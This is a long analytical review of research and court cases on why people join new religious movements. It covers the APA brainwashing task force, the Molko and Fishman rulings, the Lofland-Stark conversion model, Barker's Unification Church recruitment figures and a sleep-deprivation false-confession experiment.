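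This theory departs from the usual picture of recruits as seekers who choose. Anthony and Robbins write of "troubled persons with fragmented egos", which comes close to calling recruits defective. They can cite Galanter's converts, of whom 39% reported having had serious emotional difficulties and 30% reported having sought professional help. Barker describes idealists from respectable homes, who sound rather different, though both descriptions could fit some of the same people.

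The theory that traces conversion to an unresolved childhood conflict is also hard to test. Anthony dismissed theories of trance and conditioning because no observation could refute them, and this theory should meet the same standard. Researchers could measure all-or-nothing thinking in many young people, wait several years, and see who joined which groups. None of the studies that Anthony and Robbins cite for the theory did that.

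### The task force and the brief

In the 1980s the dispute moved into the American Psychological Association and the courts, and both sides still cite what happened there. In 1983 the Association agreed to set up a Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control, with Singer as chair and West and Langone among the members. According to the founding memorandum, which Amitrani and Di Marzio quote, the task force was to study coercive psychological techniques in cults and commercial training seminars, and to consider whether "certain people" needed protection from them. The founders were therefore already asking whether the danger came from the technique or the person.

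The Association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility received the final draft in the autumn of 1986. In *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, Thomas (1986) told the task force that most board members thought it was a good report, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. The board sent the draft to outside reviewers because the issues were important.

Before the reviews arrived, the directors of the American Psychological Association took a side in a California lawsuit against the Unification Church. Two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, were suing the church and relying on Singer as an expert. On 10 February 1987 the Association and 23 scholars, including Barker, Bromley, Richardson, Robbins and Melton, filed a brief arguing that scientists did not accept Singer's theory, that nobody could verify her data, that her informants were not impartial, and that she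 had not shown that membership caused the harm she saw in former members. They added that the supposed techniques of coercion consisted largely of flattery, prayer, lectures, singing and hiking.

Supporters of the task force protested that the Association was prejudging its own inquiry, and West sent the Association's president a letter signed by about two dozen psychologists at his university. The Association withdrew from the brief on 24 March, saying its concerns were procedural, not substantive. The 23 scholars did not withdraw, so the brief stayed before the court.

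Both outside reviewers strongly criticised the task force's report. Jeffrey Fisher, a social psychologist, wrote that no good, hard data existed in this area and that the report drew conclusions its evidence could not support. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa was inclined to share the report's low opinion of gurus, but thought that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion, honest or deceptive, and should admit it. The American Psychological Association's board declined to accept the report on 11 May. The board said in its *Memorandum* (1987) that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach, and told the task force not to suggest that the Association agreed with it. It also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

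### Two court cases

The facts set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) nearly match Singer's list of conditions. Molko was 27 and had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination when two strangers spoke to him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. He asked if they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner that evening he rode in a van to a farm several hours away, where a member accompanied him wherever he went. On his twelfth day someone told him that he was with the Unification Church, and explained that members had concealed this because people who had heard bad stories about the church would not otherwise listen. He was angry, but he stayed, and later gave the church $6,000. Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked whether her hosts were "Moonies". They said no, and told her the truth 22 days after they had met her. Deprogrammers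 hired by the parents eventually seized them both in the street.

Neither Molko nor Leal was looking for a religion, and Leal said at the start that she wanted nothing to do with one, so they make poor examples of seekers. Yet both stayed after learning the truth, so deception alone does not explain what they did.

The church argued that its lies no longer mattered because Molko and Leal both knew whose church it was before they formally joined. They replied that by then they could no longer refuse. In October 1988 the court decided that a jury could hear the claim, by a majority that the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported as 6 to 1. The court called brainwashing a controversial concept and did not say whether anyone had brainwashed Molko or Leal. It let the claims for fraud, emotional distress and the return of Molko's money proceed and rejected the claim of false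 imprisonment. The parties then settled out of court.

A year later, a state appeal court applied the ruling against a young woman whose family had won $32.5 million from the Hare Krishna movement, which the trial judge had reduced to $9.7 million. The court rejected her claim that the movement had brainwashed her so that she could not leave, because nobody had physically restrained her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*.

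The decision that did most to keep Singer's testimony out of court was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *US v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman, charged with eleven counts of mail fraud, pleaded insanity and blamed the Church of Scientology's techniques for his state of mind. According to the decision, Singer would have testified that he had long been "incredibly suggestible" and that the church's methods had worked on this existing condition. The best-known advocate of the view that such techniques are powerful was therefore prepared to say under oath that a stable trait had mattered a good deal.

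On 13 April 1990 the judge granted part of the prosecution's request to exclude her and Ofshe. He did not accept that Lifton and Schein had thought physical force essential, and he quoted a passage in which Schein extends coercive persuasion to people held by social or psychological forces, so Anthony and Robbins's reading looks too narrow there. But he also found that the theory of coercive persuasion by religious cults was "not sufficiently established to be admitted as evidence in federal law courts".

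### What the decisions settled

Introvigne wrote in 1997 that the Association had officially declared brainwashing theories about religious movements unscientific ten years earlier. In a radio programme he went further, saying it had declared brainwashing non-existent. Amitrani and Di Marzio spent two months obtaining the memorandum and found that the board had rejected a report, not a theory. Langone told them that the copy of the memorandum he received at one deposition left out the board's refusal to take a position. Introvigne answered that the board had been undecided only about unethical persuasion in general. That is hard to reconcile with the founding memorandum, which mentions "brainwashing" and religious cults.

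Amitrani and Di Marzio are right about what the board wrote, but it gives Singer's side little support. Her task force had worked on its report for about three years, and one reviewer said there were no good data to report. In 1990 the Association's division for the psychology of religion similarly resolved that there was no consensus that research had shown religious groups' usual methods to be equivalent to "mind control".

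Other judges followed the Fishman ruling, and lawsuits based on brainwashing became much harder to win. But the ruling applied the Frye standard, which depends on whether the relevant scientists generally accept a theory, and they can be wrong. The psychologist Perry London, who gave evidence for excluding Singer, made a more telling point. According to Melton, he searched fifteen years of psychological literature, covering 1,400 journals in 29 languages, and found no empirical study that supported Singer's position. This leaves the theory without support but does not show that it is false. Neither the Association nor the courts examined the opposing claim, that recruits are seekers who know what they want.

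### Why the dispute stayed open

Each side has accused the other of having something to gain. By the late 1980s Singer had taken part in more than thirty depositions and court appearances, and Melton writes that such cases took up almost all her working time and that losing them cut into her income. She and Ofshe sued the Association and several scholars for conspiring against them, but the courts dismissed the suits. On the other side, Anthony supplied arguments against her in case after case. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, add that some controversial religions sponsor academic work and that leading scholars have advised such groups on public relations. Other researchers, including Beit-Hallahmi, who had harshly criticized Singer's report, have complained of undisclosed payments.

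Some of the charges are personal. Anthony was a committed follower of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba and described mystical experiences at his tomb. Robbins was also involved in the movement, though less devoutly. Kent and Lindquist suggest that this involvement may have influenced Anthony and Robbins's conclusion that new religions did not brainwash people. That is possible, but Janja Lalich and the social psychologist Alexandra Stein spent years in political cults and came to the opposite conclusion, so personal experience doesn't favour one side. Kent also has a stake in the dispute, since his main example of unfair criticism is an attack on his own work about Scientology.

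Kent and Lindquist attribute the stalemate to the lack of an agreed way to decide who is right. Researchers who share methods can at least agree on what result would settle a dispute, but researchers in this field disagree about methods too, so they argue about each other's motives. For instance, they disagree about whether to trust former members. Zablocki compared 105 people who had left religious communities with 176 who remained, and found the former members' answers no less consistent. This supports the reliability of their answers, though consistent answers can still be mistaken.

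Scholars also disagree about what "brainwashing" refers to. Bromley complained that the word might mean a group's structure, the process it puts people through, its leaders' intentions or the effect on its members. If a group ran a harsh programme that failed on nearly everyone, a scholar who meant the process would say that brainwashing exists, while one who meant the effect would say that it doesn't. Kent and Lindquist recommend measuring the programme and its effects separately.

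The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In 2013 Barker described interviews with a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber. She concluded that social influences had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Kent and Lindquist think this may more or less settle the argument over free will, but one woman's case is limited evidence for that. Barker's conclusion does show that a critic who thinks most recruits choose for themselves can also accept that a few people, in extreme conditions, have very little choice.

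## The case that ordinary people pass through vulnerable periods

On a third view of recruitment, a great deal depends on what is happening in someone's life when the recruiter arrives. People who hold this view accept that some people are easier to recruit than others and that technique matters, but they give more weight to timing. A man who ignores an invitation one autumn might accept it the next, after losing his job and his girlfriend.

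### Seven conditions for conversion

The best-known version comes from *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), in which the sociologists Lofland and Stark studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. The group, whose name they disguised, was the early Unification Church. By mid-1963 it had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. They concluded that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a fully committed member, and that meeting all seven was apparently enough. They pictured the conditions as a funnel. Every American started at the top, because the group hoped to convert the whole country, and each condition let fewer people through.

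| Condition | What it means | Trait, state or social tie |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Acute frustration over a long time | State, often a lasting one |
| Religious outlook | Looking to God or spirits, not psychiatry or politics, to explain problems | Trait |
| Seeking | Dissatisfaction with conventional churches and a search for something better | Between trait and state |
| Turning point | Old plans or duties have just ended, or soon will | Temporary state |
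| Bond with a member | Affection for someone in the group | Social tie |
| Weak outside ties | Nobody outside is close enough to object | Missing social tie |
| Intensive contact | Daily or even hourly company of committed members | Social tie |

Lofland and Stark call the first three "predisposing conditions", because people brought them to the group, and the other four "situational contingencies", which they say arise from contact between the recruit and the members. The turning point fits oddly among the contingencies. Merwin, an early convert, had gone bankrupt after the city condemned a house he had bought to let to students. His workmate Elmer had failed at college for the second time and gone back to his parents' farm. The group caused neither event. It could befriend newcomers and fill their evenings, but it had to find people whose plans had just collapsed.

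Friendship also played a large part in conversion. A missionary won over a housewife called Bertha. Her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice followed, and then Elmer and Alice's husband, Merwin. Converts typically became fond of members while they still found the doctrine strange, and Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". For many months these five only professed belief. They began to give the group all their time and money after the missionary moved into Alice and Merwin's house.

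A tie to someone outside the group could stop the process. One newly married student grew close to the missionary and began to accept her teaching, but his wife tried to believe it and could not. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true.

Lofland and Stark wanted to dispel the idea of a "deep" connection between a creed and the sort of person who adopts it. They thought converts joined this group rather than another unusual religion mainly because its members were there at the time. They also thought the converts' problems were like many other people's, only more acute and longer lasting. But the missionary and two early converts had hallucinations before they joined, unlike many of the later converts, so those three are poor examples of ordinary people.

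### Free time and few competing ties

Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, turned from what recruits want to their structural availability, which means having free time and few competing ties. Availability differs from unhappiness. A cheerful student with nothing to do in July is available, while a man nursing his dying mother may be wretched but has little free time. The student is the likelier recruit if availability matters more than distress.

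The availability explanation also has to account for people often joining through friends. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts research on political movements, which stresses dense networks, with research on religious ones, which stresses the lack of them. The two are compatible if a recruit needs one tie to the group and few ties to people who would discourage joining.

Even so, not every group needs recruits with weak outside ties. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, examined the seven conditions using Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted for practical and spiritual benefits. Snow had taken part in the movement for a year and a half, and they also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Of the 330 converts whose testimonies gave enough detail, 82% had joined through a friend or relative. Members generally kept their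 outside friendships, which the movement encouraged because every friend was a possible convert. Snow and Phillips suggest that the early Unification Church differed because its members lived together. A group that asks for a few evenings a week usually does not have to compete with a recruit's family the way a live-in group does.

### Between affiliations

Margaret Singer emphasized technique but also thought timing mattered. In Education Week's *Who Joins Cults?* (1982), she describes recruits as "usually lonely and between meaningful attachments". Most of the members she had dealt with were mildly to moderately depressed when they joined. Some had missed out on the college they wanted or had had an abortion, and others were between romances or jobs and belonged to nothing else at the time. Gitelson and Reed (1981) report that clinicians who worked with cult members also described the vulnerable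 period as a time of depression and of being between affiliations.

In the same article, Robert Schecter, who worked for an anti-cult organisation, argues that cults must be powerful because most of their recruits come from normal, happy families. But people from happy families can still be going through a bad period when a cult recruits them.

Besides timing, Singer allowed for lasting differences between people, as she did in the Fishman case. She told Education Week that comfortable upper-middle-class young people were the most vulnerable, while those from fundamentalist families seldom joined because they knew the Bible too well. In her 1979 article *Coming Out of the Cults*, she attributes former members' worst after-effects to the groups' conditioning practices acting on "some especially susceptible persons". Her opponents in court mainly attacked her claims about technique, and many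 of them also appealed to timing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Brainwashing (Debate)*, one common explanation among mainstream scholars was the strain of passing from adolescence to adulthood.

Some recruiters apparently sought out people at such moments. In a passage from *Cults in Our Midst*, reproduced on the readers' site 1000Kitap, former members describe their instructions. One had to get a job in a university registrar's office and approach students who came to drop courses. Another stood outside the student counselling service and invited lonely people to dinner.

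These stories show what recruiters believed, but the targeting they describe makes it harder to tell whether the recruiters were right. If recruiters approach 500 lonely students and 100 contented ones, and 2% of each group join, ten of the twelve recruits will be lonely, even though lonely students were no more likely to join when approached.

### Universal, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

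Philosophers and legal scholars use "vulnerability" more broadly, to mean openness to any kind of harm, including illness, poverty and exploitation. Susceptibility to manipulation is only a small part of it. The legal scholar Martha Fineman argued in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that vulnerability is "universal and constant" and part of the human condition. She wanted the state to respond to everyone's needs, not only to discrimination against particular groups. But a constant condition cannot by itself explain why a person joins a group this year and not last year. Fineman acknowledges in *Beyond Identities* (2012) the paradox that people experience this universal condition in particular and very different ways.

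Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, try to resolve the tension by separating three overlapping kinds.

- Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people. Everyone can go hungry, for example, though the degree of inherent vulnerability varies with age, health and disability.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, as when a flood drives a family into emergency housing.
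- Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abuse or injustice, or from help that makes matters worse. A person with a cognitive disability who needs a carer may suffer abuse from that carer.

They also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which could take effect, from occurrent vulnerability, which is taking effect now. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to starvation, but few people in rich countries are occurrently so. In recruitment, the wish for company leaves nearly everyone dispositionally open to a friendly stranger, and a move to a new city can make that openness occurrent. The case of the recruiter outside the counselling service comes close to pathogenic vulnerability, because a service meant to help lonely students also gathered them where she could find them.

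The flood example shows that vulnerability may not be temporary. Rogers and colleagues point out that an insured family in a rich country may recover within weeks, while a family in a poor country with little support may never recover. If loneliness or hardship lasts for years, a psychologist who tests someone twice, two years apart, may get the same result and mistake the person's vulnerability for a trait.

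Rogers and colleagues also discuss the objection that the word "vulnerable" stops being useful once it applies to nearly everyone. It no longer helps anyone decide whose needs are urgent, and it can lead officials to treat whole groups as unable to decide for themselves. The idea of vulnerable periods has a similar weakness when used as an explanation.

### Almost everyone has had a recent upset

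Lofland and Stark counted many kinds of events as turning points, including moving house, losing a job, and finishing, failing or leaving school. They also counted changes that a convert was about to face. Minnie Mae's turning point was that her youngest child was no longer at home all day. Finding such an event in a convert's life may mean little, because most young adults may be near one at any given time. Suppose they have two of these changes a year on average, at random times, and that a change counts if it happens within six months before or after someone approaches them. The chance of having none in that year is e⁻², or about 14%, so about 86% of young adults would be at a turning point whenever anybody approached them. With one change a year, the figure is still 63%.

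In Snow and Phillips's sample, 72% of converts mentioned an event that could pass for a turning point, such as a divorce, a lost job or the military draft. Adding those who called themselves hippies or wanderers brought the figure to about 93%. Converts also mentioned an average of about three personal problems each, but such problems were common among ordinary Americans too. In a 1957 survey that Snow and Phillips cite, 75% of adults reported problems in raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Without a comparison group of non-converts, they argue, nobody can say that such events and problems cause conversion. They also note Heirich's finding that stress was not enough to explain conversions to Catholic Pentecostalism.

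The problem is worse when people describe their past moods from memory. One Nichiren Shoshu convert said he had been "a total loser" before joining, but added that at the time he had thought he was "pretty cool". Converts have a reason to remember their earlier lives as bleak, because the group then gets credit for the improvement. Former members may also prefer to remember being depressed, because depression, like brainwashing, spares them blame for joining. About three-quarters of the people in Singer's discussion groups had left their cults through court orders that their families obtained, and they described their earlier moods only afterwards. So converts and former members may agree that they joined at a low point, even if they disagree completely about the group, and both may be exaggerating.

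Snow and Phillips go further and suggest that conversion usually produces the turning point. Converts who used the phrase often meant a moment after they had joined. A nurse, for instance, dated hers to the movement's San Diego convention. This is a good argument about feelings but a weaker one about events, because joining a movement can change how someone feels about a divorce, or whether he mentions it, but not whether he had already divorced. Of the seven conditions, Snow and Phillips consider only the bond with a member and intensive contact essential. Their evidence shows that people can convert without having been religious seekers, but not whether a recent job loss raises the odds of conversion.

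According to Breschel in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Lofland later revised the model heavily and said he had not meant it for wider application. Yet Snow and Phillips point out that in 1966 he had called its application "universal". Other writers loosened the theory. Rambo's *Conversion* (1989) treats conversion as a process with many causes, inseparable from a person's relationships and surroundings. That is probably true, but it is so general that hardly any case could contradict it.

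To test the claim about timing, researchers would have to measure people's states before anyone approached them. They could follow several thousand new students, for example, and ask each month about mood, friends, free time and recent losses. They would decide in advance which events counted as making someone vulnerable, and for how long. They would also record every approach, including those that failed, to compare students who accepted an invitation with those who refused a similar one. If students who had just lost a parent or a partner accepted no more often than the rest, that would be evidence against the claim.

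A difference between the two groups would not be enough to establish the claim, because some people lose jobs and partners more often than others, and whatever causes those losses might also make them easier to persuade. The researchers would therefore need to compare each student's responses at different times. A student who refused an invitation in October and accepted a similar one in February, after her father's death, would count in favour of the claim, while one who accepted before a loss and refused after it would count against it.

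## What recruitment figures can and cannot show

If a strong technique can recruit almost anyone, most people who go through it should join. Eileen Barker checked this at residential workshops in the London area that the Unification Church ran for potential recruits. Unlike the clinicians, she counted everyone who came, including those who left without joining.

### Barker's count

The samples were large for research of this kind. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one. Barker also interviewed people, took part in workshops and questioned her matched group of outsiders.

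Of 1,000 people who attended an overnight programme in 1979, about 900 had no further involvement. About 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, gives a slightly higher figure of 10% for those who joined for more than a week, and 4% for full-time members after two years. By either account, at least half of those who joined had left within two years.

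*In God's Name* explains that Barker was testing the claim, made by newspapers and opponents of the church, that its methods were irresistible and irreversible. If the workshop alone determined the outcome, every guest should have joined, but nine in ten did not. Most of those who did join left later, without help from deprogrammers. Many years afterwards, Barker found that the vast majority of the first children born to members had also left, though the church had been able to influence them throughout their childhood.

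This refutes Hunter's idea of a technique that turns anyone into a living puppet. It is a much weaker test of whether the workshop had a strong effect. Suppose one in 10,000 similar young people would have joined without attending a workshop. A workshop that raised the chance to 4% would have made joining 400 times as likely, even though 96% of guests still didn't join. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to invite some people at random and leave others alone, then compare how many in each group joined. Barker concluded only that the workshop was not sufficient for conversion. It was not always necessary either, since she met a few members who had joined after reading the church's scripture on their own.

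Barker counted a decision as a choice if the person could foresee the options and used past experience and existing values to decide between them. If two guests spent the same weekend and decided differently, they must have differed in some way when they arrived, unless luck or small differences in how members treated them explain it. That difference could be a lasting character trait, or a circumstance such as a bad month or a fiancé waiting at home. Her count shows that what guests brought with them affected their decisions, but not whether it was their character or their circumstances.

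### Is 4% a small number?

Michael Langone and others who think that cults practise mind control reply that 4% is remarkably high. They compare it with the stadium crusades of the American evangelist Billy Graham, where only about 1% of the audience reportedly came forward when called. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, whereas the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries.

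The comparison understates their case in one respect. The 4% were still members after two years, while the 1% had only come forward on the night, and we wouldn't expect all of them to be as committed two years later. But the comparison is unfair to the evangelist in other respects, because many people in the stadium were presumably Christians already, and he had them for an evening instead of a weekend.

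The workshop guests had also selected themselves by agreeing to spend a weekend with a religious group, or with people whose purpose they did not fully know. If one in 50 of the people members approached had agreed to come (another invented figure), 4% of guests would be 0.08% of everyone approached, or fewer than one in a thousand. The church's success rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is calculated from workshop guests or from everyone approached.

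Langone's side also argues that a low recruitment rate cannot show that mind control doesn't exist. A painkiller may work even though it fails for some patients. On this view, the workshop only gives the group an opportunity, and the real programme begins with those who stay. Zablocki similarly distinguished recruiting members from brainwashing them.

These writers are right that a technique can be real and fail often. But a doctor would still want to know whether patients who took a painkiller recovered faster than patients who didn't, and Barker's figures don't give either side that kind of comparison. If the result depends on the person as well as the technique, as these writers accept, then the 4% also doesn't support Clark's or Zimbardo's claim that nearly anyone is susceptible.

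### Whether guests could leave, and whether they slept

What the count shows also depends on what the church did to its guests. West, whom Anthony and Robbins quote, thought that cults deliberately kept their followers short of sleep. Barker describes a weekend cut off from the outside world. Guests had little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and someone was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Sexton, summarizing Barker's book, adds that members smothered guests with affection, withheld important information about the church and gave them no time to reflect, and he compares these methods to a salesman's.

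In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop under an assumed identity at Camp K, in northern California. She expected brainwashing techniques and found none, but she was struck by how effectively the members influenced her through subtler means. She thought that teaching young people to look out for brainwashing would not prepare them for this kind of influence. Barker (2018), who also did research at Camp K, recalls in *The Unification Church* that members asked guests for their dreams each morning before breakfast and then explained what the dreams really meant.

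Nine in ten of Barker's guests went home, so they evidently could leave, at least when the weekend was over. This doesn't show that they could have left halfway through, which may have been harder on a farm several hours from the city, like the one where Molko stayed. Critics of the church considered its Californian camp at Boonville more systematic and more effective than its centres elsewhere. If they were right, London's 4% is a poor guide to what happened at Boonville.

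Former members give conflicting accounts of their groups. Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of research from the years after the Jonestown deaths, reports that people who left on their own condemned their groups much less than people who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammers may have taught their clients to see the group as sinister, or parents may have paid for deprogramming mainly when the group had treated their children worst.

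How to interpret the count depends partly on how much the guests slept, which is disputed. If they were exhausted, most of them still did not join, despite both exhaustion and flattery. If they slept normally, nobody can tell from these figures how many more would have joined after two bad nights. In either case, the guests who joined and those who went home had followed much the same timetable, so the timetable alone cannot explain why only some joined.

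Deception complicates Barker's conclusion more seriously. Galanter estimated, from conversations with members, that the church had recruited about half its members by deceptive means during its peak years in the early 1970s. Sexton reports that in Barker's own survey, 18% of American members said they had not realised until after joining that the church was Moon's. People who do not know which organisation they are joining cannot foresee their options. By Barker's definition, then, these members had not fully chosen the Unification Church when they joined, though they may have chosen to stay.

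### How joiners differed from the rest

*The making of a Moonie* (Barker, 1989; first published in 1984) gives suggestibility and susceptibility a chapter each. If the Unification Church had selected gullible people, its members should have seemed more suggestible than guests who left without joining or young people who had never met the church. Sexton reports that no factors of this kind "emerged forcefully". Members were no less educated or more disturbed than the others. About two-thirds of members in the West were men, and most were in their twenties. Nationality often made more difference than membership, since British members resembled the British comparison group more than they resembled European or American members.

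This is fairly good evidence against a large difference in suggestibility, but it could miss a moderate one. Barker relied on questionnaires and interviews, and people are not always good judges of how easily others sway them. Her sample of 224 also consisted of current members, so it probably left out people who joined readily and were soon talked into leaving. If very suggestible people tend to do this, a survey of members will contain few of them.

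Barker asked people what their ideals had been when the church approached them. Sexton reports that the answer that best separated members from the others was "'Something' but did not know what", which members chose more often than success in a career or spiritual fulfilment. Barker wrote in 2018 that the church offered converts something they felt was missing from their lives, "or could be easily led to feel" was missing. People who arrived with a vague longing and people who acquired one at the workshop might both give the same answer a year later, so the answer alone does not show whether a member was already a seeker or had yielded to the workshop.

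The other difference was timing. Members tended to have had a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than usual, as if their adolescence had been delayed. Most people probably have such a dip, and many have it at fifteen, when they live at home and a missionary is unlikely to invite them away for the weekend. If members had theirs at 22, it may have coincided with the invitation. This fits a vulnerable period better than a fixed weakness. However, members described their past after they had joined, and Barker herself observed in 1986 that accounts of conversion become more selective over time.

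Barker's most severe criticism of her colleagues was that few of them used comparison groups. She cites a report that attributed cult membership to the wish for a family, a spiritual search, security, independence from parents, rebellion, adventure, attention, idealism and dead-end jobs. She remarks that readers of such work might wonder why not all young adults are members.

In an American study, Galanter compared 104 guests at a workshop programme. About 71% left within the first two days, about a fifth left during the longer workshops that followed, and 9% joined, which is close to Barker's figure. The most informative comparison is between the joiners and the guests who left late, because both groups had liked the first weekend enough to stay on. The joiners had weaker ties to people outside the church than the late leavers did, which agrees with Lofland and Stark's view that outside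 ties can stop a conversion. But only nine people joined, so chance could have produced the difference. Weak ties can also be lasting, as for a man who has never had close friends, or temporary, as for a woman who moved to the city last week.

To test whether stress leads people to convert, the sociologist Max Heirich questioned Catholics who had become Pentecostals and a comparison group of Catholics who had not. Both groups often reported recent stress, so it could not explain much of the difference between them.

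Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart*, seems to contradict Heirich. The converts in her study reported more stressful childhoods and adolescences than non-converts, and an unusually large number had grown up without a father or in conflict with him. Converts may well exaggerate old quarrels, but they are unlikely to be mistaken about whether their fathers lived at home. Ullman and Heirich can both be right, because Heirich asked about recent trouble and Ullman found trouble that began many years earlier. If her result holds generally, it suggests that converts differ from non-converts in some lasting way, though not necessarily in how gullible they are.

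### Three accounts of the same forty people

The same count can fit very different ideas of who is susceptible. If 40 of the 1,000 guests at a hypothetical workshop join, three explanations could each account for that number.

- Every guest had the same 4% chance. Which 40 joined depended on accidents, such as who sat next to them at lunch.
- Forty guests were certain to join, because of some lasting trait, and the other 960 were immune.
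- A fifth of the guests, 200 people, were going through a bad period. One in five of them joined, and nobody else was at risk.

The number of people who joined by the end of the weekend cannot separate these accounts, since each produces 40 members. To tell them apart, the church could invite the 960 refusers again a year later, when the earlier bad periods had passed and a different fifth of the guests were having one. Or a researcher could record before the first weekend who was in a bad period, and then look at who joined.

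| Account | Join at the first weekend | Join when the 960 refusers return a year later | First-weekend joiners who were in a bad period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 40 | about 38 | about 8 |
| A fixed few | 40 | 0 | about 8 |
| Bad periods | 40 | about 38 | 40 |

The second invitation distinguishes the fixed-few account from the other two, because under that account nobody is left to recruit. Under either of the others, about 38 people (4% of 960) should join, so telling those two apart requires measuring the guests' state beforehand. If bad periods make no difference, a fifth of the joiners should be in one, the same share as among all guests. That gives 8 of the 40 joiners under the first two accounts, compared with all 40 under the third.

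The timing of the second invitation matters too. If the church invited the refusers back after a week, the 160 people who had said no during a bad period would mostly still be in it. A fifth of them, or 32, would join. The first account still predicts about 38, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

The accounts also differ on what would happen to someone who kept accepting invitations. If each weekend carries a fresh 4% chance of joining, a person has about an even chance of having joined after 17 weekends. The same is true under the third account if bad periods come and go at random between weekends. Under the second, the total never rises above the original 40. The first weekend's figures would be the same whether "it could happen to anyone" was nearly true or plainly false.

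Results from real guests would be harder to interpret. Those who refused once have learned what the weekend is like, and those willing to come back may be unusually interested, so a similar invitation from a different group would be a better test. The three accounts are also extremes. More likely, everybody has some chance of joining, the chance is much higher for some people than for others, and it rises for everyone in a bad period. To estimate how much each factor contributes, researchers would need both observations and many more than 40 joiners.

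Barker's results are evidence against the version of the second account in which the fixed few are distinguished by high suggestibility. They are compatible with a version in which the lasting trait is religious seriousness or a wish to improve the world. The late dip in happiness among the members she studied fits the third account, but she learned of it only afterwards.

A study in Hong Kong did measure people before some of them converted to Christianity. C. Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues followed 711 Chinese people from 2009 to 2012, according to PsyPost (2018). Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46, or about 10%, had converted by the end. The researchers found no evidence that personality, values, general beliefs about how the world works or psychological symptoms predicted who would convert.

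This avoids relying on converts' later accounts of their past, and it counts against the idea that converts have a distinctive personality or long-standing distress. But 46 converts are too few to rule out a modest effect. The study also covered conversion to Christianity in general, so many of the converts may never have experienced anything like a Unification Church weekend. And it could easily have missed a short bad period. If a woman's father died in the spring of 2011 and a friend took her to church that summer, her 2009 questionnaire would predate both events by two years.

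## What sleep loss, grief, isolation and strain do to resistance

Experimenters can keep volunteers awake all night, leave them out of a game or make them anxious, and then try to influence them. If they choose at random who gets this treatment, a large difference between the groups in how many people yield is good evidence that the sleep loss, exclusion or anxiety caused it. Nobody can do this with bereavement, which is one reason researchers know much more about tired people than about grieving ones.

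### A sleepless night and a false accusation

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested whether a night without sleep makes innocent people more likely to confess. The 88 participants, all Michigan State University students, came to the laboratory three times for computer tasks and questionnaires. They repeatedly read a warning never to press the Escape key because it could destroy valuable data. About a week after the first session, they returned at 10 p.m. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, and the other half stayed awake all night while staff watched them.

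In the morning each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory, supposedly written by a member of staff. According to the statement, the student had pressed Escape at the first session and spoiled the data. The accusation was false, and people seldom hit Escape by accident because it is in a corner of the keyboard. The experimenters asked each student to confirm the statement and type their name under it, and asked once more if the student refused.

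| | Slept | Awake all night | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 4.5 (1.7 to 11.8) |
| Signed after one or two requests | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) | 3.4 (1.4 to 8.2) |

The chance of signing at the first request rose from 18% to 50% after a sleepless night. That is not quite three times as high, although the odds were 4.5 times as high. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024), a review of the subject, describes sleep-deprived people as "five times more likely" to sign, which is a common mistake with odds ratios. The estimate is rough because each group had only 44 students, but even the bottom of the range would be a noticeable effect.

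Even among the rested students, 39% signed something untrue after two fairly mild requests, so the situation had a considerable effect without exhaustion.

Failure to read does not seem to explain why the tired students signed. When the experimenters gave everyone a list of things they might have done in the laboratory, some of them invented, such as drinking a beer, only two students failed to sort them correctly, and excluding those two did not change the result. Mood did not explain the result either, since students who signed and students who refused were in similar moods. The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high for students who rated their sleepiness 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale as for other students. However, this comparison pools the two groups, and most of the very sleepy students had presumably been up all night, so it may largely repeat the main result.

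The sleepless night raised the odds of signing much more among students who had given many quick wrong answers to three puzzles at the first session. Frenda and colleagues used these answers as a measure of impulsive thinking. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the student has to work out what the ball costs. The quick answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

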